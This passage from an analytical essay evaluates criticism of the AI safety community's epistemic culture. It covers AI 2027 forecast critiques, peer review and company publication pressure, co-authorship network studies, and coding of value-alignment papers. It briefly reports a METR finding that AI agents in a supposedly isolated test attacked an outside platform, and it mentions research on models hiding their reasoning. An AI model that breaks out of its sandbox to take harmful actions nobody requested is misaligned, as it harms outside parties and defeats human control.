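Criticism from inside is easier to find. In June 2025 a forum writer called titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. One target was a version in which the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to *D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + ... = 10*D*, where *D* is the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes six months, AI can do tasks of unlimited length within five years, whether it starts from tasks of an hour or of a second. Much of the result therefore comes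 from this assumption, though readers might attribute it to data.

Forum critics summarise the *AI 2027* team's defence as "bad model better than no model". That is reasonable for people who are thinking aloud and will revise their model later, and the team has since replaced its model. The defence is weaker once the forecast reaches a mass audience. The first video on 80,000 Hours' new channel was about *AI 2027*, and viewers were unlikely to look for the growth assumption.

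The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar experience with its expert panel. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* argued that respondents had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress and couldn't reject all three. Then titotal explained a further error in the question's framing, and commenters under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for revising its report. A closed community wouldn't behave like this, but these critics share the forecasters' language of medians and scenarios. Their success doesn't tell us how the community treats someone who rejects that language altogether, as the commenter on the Future Fund's prize did.

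### Speculation and the evidence since

Ahmed went further in interviews than she and her co-authors did in their abstract and introduction. In May 2024 she told Hendrix that "manufactured urgency" about AI safety appeared to be leading policymakers towards policies that might change nothing. She contrasted present-day problems, whose solutions can be tested, with "this fully speculative space". She gave the example of AI-assisted bioweapons, saying that instructions have long been online and that an attacker would still have to make the weapon.

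In August 2026 METR reported on a large group of AI agents that had attacked an outside platform during a test that was supposed to be isolated. This supports an early step in the argument for existential risk, that capable systems may take harmful actions nobody asked for, so it is no longer fair to call the argument "fully speculative". The later steps, from such an incident to a permanent loss of human control, remain much more speculative. The incident also isn't evidence against Ahmed's point about bioweapons, which concerns what people do with AI.

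The charge of manufactured urgency combines a claim that concern about AI risk was promoted with a claim that it is unwarranted. There is some evidence of promotion. Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on recent *TIME* lists of influential people in AI came from AI safety. Readers could mistake that for a consensus. But policymakers hadn't simply yielded to the promotion by the time she spoke. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, noted that a bipartisan Senate roadmap published the same month as the article made headlines for its focus on innovation, although it had a section on AI risks. Ahmed's best point is that legislators have limited time. This still holds given the new evidence, because even a real danger can take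 their time away from discrimination or wrongful arrests, which they already know how to reduce.

She also wondered on Overthink what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time came. Counting from April 2024, the earliest deadline is April 2027, when people who gave the shortest timelines should have to answer her question.

A 2025 talk by Ahmed, announced by UC Santa Cruz (2025), asked how AGI went from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers treat as inevitable. A complete answer would cover the grants, the campus groups and the newsroom fellows, but it wouldn't establish whether AGI is coming. A belief that a student adopted because a friend lent them a book can still be true, and rejecting it because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

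The origin of a belief matters when people offer agreement as evidence for it. If a hundred researchers believe something because they all read the same three books, a policymaker should give their agreement far less weight than that of a hundred people who reached the belief separately. The same is true of sceptics who learned their scepticism from one another. The logs of an attack, however, are equally good evidence whoever paid for the investigation, provided that outsiders can inspect them.

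## Research papers, peer review and whose knowledge is left out

Where people publish AI safety research partly determines whether outsiders can inspect it. In a passage of *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that Smart and colleagues quote, Ahmed and colleagues criticize the AI safety community's research and policy proposals for converging on "a narrow set of technical solutions" and not engaging with work outside the community's ideological and disciplinary boundaries. Together with Ahmed's remark on Overthink about unreviewed forum posts, the passage suggests a literature that insiders publish, check and build on by themselves.

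### A forum post and a journal article

Someone who finds a new way to make a model hide its reasoning can post the result on LessWrong the same afternoon. Readers comment within hours and the author corrects mistakes, but nobody has to read the post, and critics can't force the author to fix an error. A journal editor would send the result to a few specialists, who can ask for more experiments or recommend rejection, and the author would usually wait months.

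Machine learning conferences are faster than journals, but Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". So researchers throughout machine learning post papers on preprint servers first, and many readers have seen the important ones before the conference starts.

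Researchers also have reasons besides speed to skip review. Reviewing is unpaid, and according to Transformer, overworked computer scientists increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, reported three explanations that safety researchers outside academia tend to give: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write a machine learning paper, and they're too busy and nobody wants to. The first is a good reason only if nobody outside their circle could spot their mistakes. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, keep reinventing existing methods. A reviewer from natural language processing would often catch this.

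Forum criticism has the advantage of being public, as titotal's critique of *AI 2027* was, whereas most journal reviews stay private. But forums depend on whoever chooses to comment, while a journal editor can ask a sceptic from another discipline to review a paper.

Company research goes through a different kind of check. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and commented mostly on how they would look. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This pressure is commercial and would exist even at a company with no longtermists.

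Some readers thought Transformer's article was unfair. One commented, without giving figures, that most scholars in the MATS training programme do publish at a main conference and that the rest work on things academics find uninteresting. Another said most of the critique was a few years out of date and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Silva's count leaves out forum posts and preprints, so it can't show what share of safety research goes through review. It also sorts papers by topic, and many of their authors may have no tie to the community that Ahmed et al. describe. Still, these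 conferences accepted about eight times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2023, the last full year before Ahmed et al. published their paper in April 2024, so a general claim that AI safety avoids peer review would now be wrong.

### Who writes with whom

A complaint about exclusion can mean that a group talks mostly to itself, that it discounts outside expertise, or that it silences people whom AI has harmed. These accusations differ a lot in seriousness and need different evidence. The first is the easiest to measure, because papers list their co-authors.

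In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety or ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classed authors as safety researchers if their papers matched only safety keywords, as ethics researchers if their papers matched only ethics keywords, and as "mixed" otherwise. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side.

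The two sides are of similar size, so chance alone would give about 50%, and the separation is real. But the figure appears to leave out the mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with others in ethics. For every 100 ties within safety, those percentages imply 36 ties across the divide and 77 within ethics, and 177 out of 213 is 83.1%. That calculation includes no ties to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the people in the network. Some of them may be mixed only because their abstracts happened to contain a word from each list, but the headline figure still omits half the field's regular authors.

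Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links across the divide are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as in most sciences. The separation they measure is also milder than the word "schism" suggests. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within the same distance.

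The study covers neither journals nor preprints, and people can read and use others' work without ever writing with them. But it is good evidence that safety researchers mostly collaborate with one another, and it shows nearly the same for ethics researchers.

A 2026 post by a group of social science PhD students, *What holds AI safety together?*, looks at connections inside AI safety. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and asked whether universities, companies and non-profits keep to their own kind. The standard measure is assortativity:

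assortativity = (share of ties within a type − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The students found a score of 0.087, on a scale where 1 means that institutions work only with their own type and 0 means that type makes no difference. If 40% of ties would fall within a type by chance, that score means about 45% do. The same formula gives roughly 0.66 for Roytburg and Miller's figures, again without the mixed authors, so collaboration is far more divided between safety and ethics than between types of institution within safety.

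The big companies are an exception. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of the 200 papers than any other institutions, but they rank well below elite universities on a measure of how closely an institution is tied to other well-connected ones. Their staff seem to write papers mostly with colleagues at the same company.

The students compiled their list of papers by hand from landmark papers, forums and expert reading lists, to capture what practitioners see as the canon. One commenter pointed out that MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, and that fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions, which might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed to check. A larger sample would help them do so, but a canon chosen by insiders can't show how the field treats work it ignores.

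### Whose expertise counts

Accusing AI safety researchers of discounting outside expertise is more serious than accusing them of keeping to themselves, because it implies that they have made a judgement about what other people know. The study of value alignment by Smart and colleagues is the most directly relevant to this accusation, but Ahmed is the second of its six authors, so it isn't independent of the 2024 paper.

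Two members of the team read each of the 94 papers. The team found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 82% use preferences as a proxy for values. These preferences typically come from a person or another model picking the better of two answers. The team also found that 91% of the papers don't identify which group of people the values belong to. In a longer abstract, Smart and colleagues add that alignment researchers "seldom" consult the disciplines that study values, such as anthropology and philosophy.

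That last claim matters most here, but it has the least evidence. None of the thirteen questions the team asked about each paper covered which disciplines it cites. Some of the papers do use psychology, including Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The sample also biases the result, because it started from four papers that are largely about training models on human feedback, and researchers who cite those papers were already likely to treat values as preferences.

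The readings are shaky too. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but since most papers don't, chance would produce much of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.22, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average 70%. They discussed many of the disagreements, but not all. The finding that most of these papers don't define values probably still holds, but the finer percentages may not.

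Engineers can deliberately leave values undefined. In their paper on training models to follow instructions, OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers. That's a reasonable division of labour if someone else works out whose preferences ought to count. Smart and colleagues worry that companies will sell the resulting models before anyone has worked that out. They say the European Parliament, for example, chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company claimed its method was value-aligned.

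In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them about "human research", meaning data collected from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Participants rated how useful human and non-human methods would be for studying four dangers. For a severe, present danger, researchers with a sociotechnical background (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it) rated human methods 0.74 points higher than non-human methods. The gap was 0.32 points smaller for technical researchers, so they also preferred human methods, by an estimated 0.4 points. For a severe but distant danger such as human extinction, their preference nearly disappeared.

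Technical researchers discount evidence from human studies, but only modestly, and they have some decent reasons. A governance researcher called existing experiments on how people work with AI badly designed and poorly controlled. Lack of money and time are bigger obstacles. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another lost a grant and couldn't run a $300,000 human study. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as a barrier at 2.6 and a preference not to do such research at 1.3. Prestige also plays a part. One woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

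Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics people together, and only 32 respondents were primarily technical. They suspect the real gap is wider, since the people most sceptical of human research were less likely to take part. That is plausible, but "technical" here refers to a research area, and the survey doesn't show whether effective altruists discount human research more than other computer scientists do.

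AI safety and AI ethics also share many concerns, despite their quarrels. Bo and colleagues' respondents largely agreed across disciplines about which dangers were severe, and rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks. Roytburg and Miller match safety's work on interpretability with ethics' demand for transparency, and human oversight of powerful systems with accountability. According to Bo and colleagues, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe four ways researchers deal with the other side, from radical confrontation to "critical bridging", and argue for spaces where the two sides can have productive exchanges. If the disagreement is mostly about methods, researchers can start work on a shared problem without first agreeing about the far future.

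### People harmed by AI

Silencing is the most serious charge and the hardest to establish. Silva's results appear to support it. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in their titles or abstracts and none names Black communities. Another 77 papers do name them, but Silva's method classified them all as ethics papers rather than safety papers.

This result follows partly from Silva's definitions. The instructions classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem of highly capable models. Silva acknowledges this and adds other measures, including the vocabulary researchers use. Only three of 254 papers focused on race described the racial harm in safety terms, which does show how researchers label their work. But in *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simpler definition, on which any research that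 aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. They argue that this definition is in tension with how people in the field talk. If it were used, many of the 77 papers would be safety papers, and Silva's count would no longer be zero.

An abstract that doesn't mention a group of people is also weak evidence that anyone silenced them. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, but that doesn't show that AI safety suppresses people who worry about scheming. Most of the papers are about how models work internally, attacks on them or ways of training them, and don't mention any particular group of people.

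Silva's more specific examples are better. Several teams found that toxicity filters, "detoxification" or alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These findings are about the safety field's own tools, but the researchers framed and published them as ethics. If the people who build the filters never read that work, they will keep making the same mistake. That would be a serious failure to listen, but it would not amount to silencing. Showing that people were silenced would take evidence about those who tried to speak, such as rejected papers or ignored complaints.

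Ahmed and colleagues set parallel communities aside, so their paper is best suited to supporting the charge that people in AI safety talk mostly to one another. The passage about narrow technical solutions gives some reason to suspect that members also discount outside expertise, but they may never have come across the relevant disciplines. A study of one community's forums, forecasts, prizes and papers can't show whether outsiders were silenced, because it can't identify those who tried to join the conversation and gave up.

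### What later authors take from the paper

Other writers have used the paper to support larger claims. Bo and colleagues cite its preprint among critics who say that ties to effective altruism and longtermism made AI safety ideologically homogeneous and shut out other voices. *Contesting AI Safety*, in Tech Policy Press, presents Ahmed et al. as describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. Silva cites the preprint when calling AI safety an epistemic culture that has come to dominate AI governance. To establish that dominance, someone would have to compare this community's influence with that of company lobbyists, the military, civil rights groups and everyone else who wants something from AI policy.

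*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls Ahmed et al.'s paper an ethnography, though the paper's abstract and introduction don't use that label. It also cites the paper for the risk of a "monoculture", and proposes a code of research practice in response. The code would require researchers to make their results verifiable, document their work, disclose what red teams found when they deliberately attacked a system, and share research artefacts publicly. Outsiders could then read and challenge the community's claims, even if it became tight-knit.

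The code would probably do the most good at companies, where communications staff now influence what gets published. Mandatory sharing is difficult because some artefacts, such as a working attack on a deployed model, are dangerous to publish, and companies would be tempted to stretch any exception. The code also does little to change which questions people ask. For example, a team could document every step in building a toxicity filter without ever asking a speaker of African American English to try it.

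Bo and colleagues address that more directly by proposing that funders budget for the higher cost of human studies and that universities offer joint supervision to students whose own advisers discourage such work. They also warn against "human-washing", where researchers recruit participants for appearance's sake and learn little from them.
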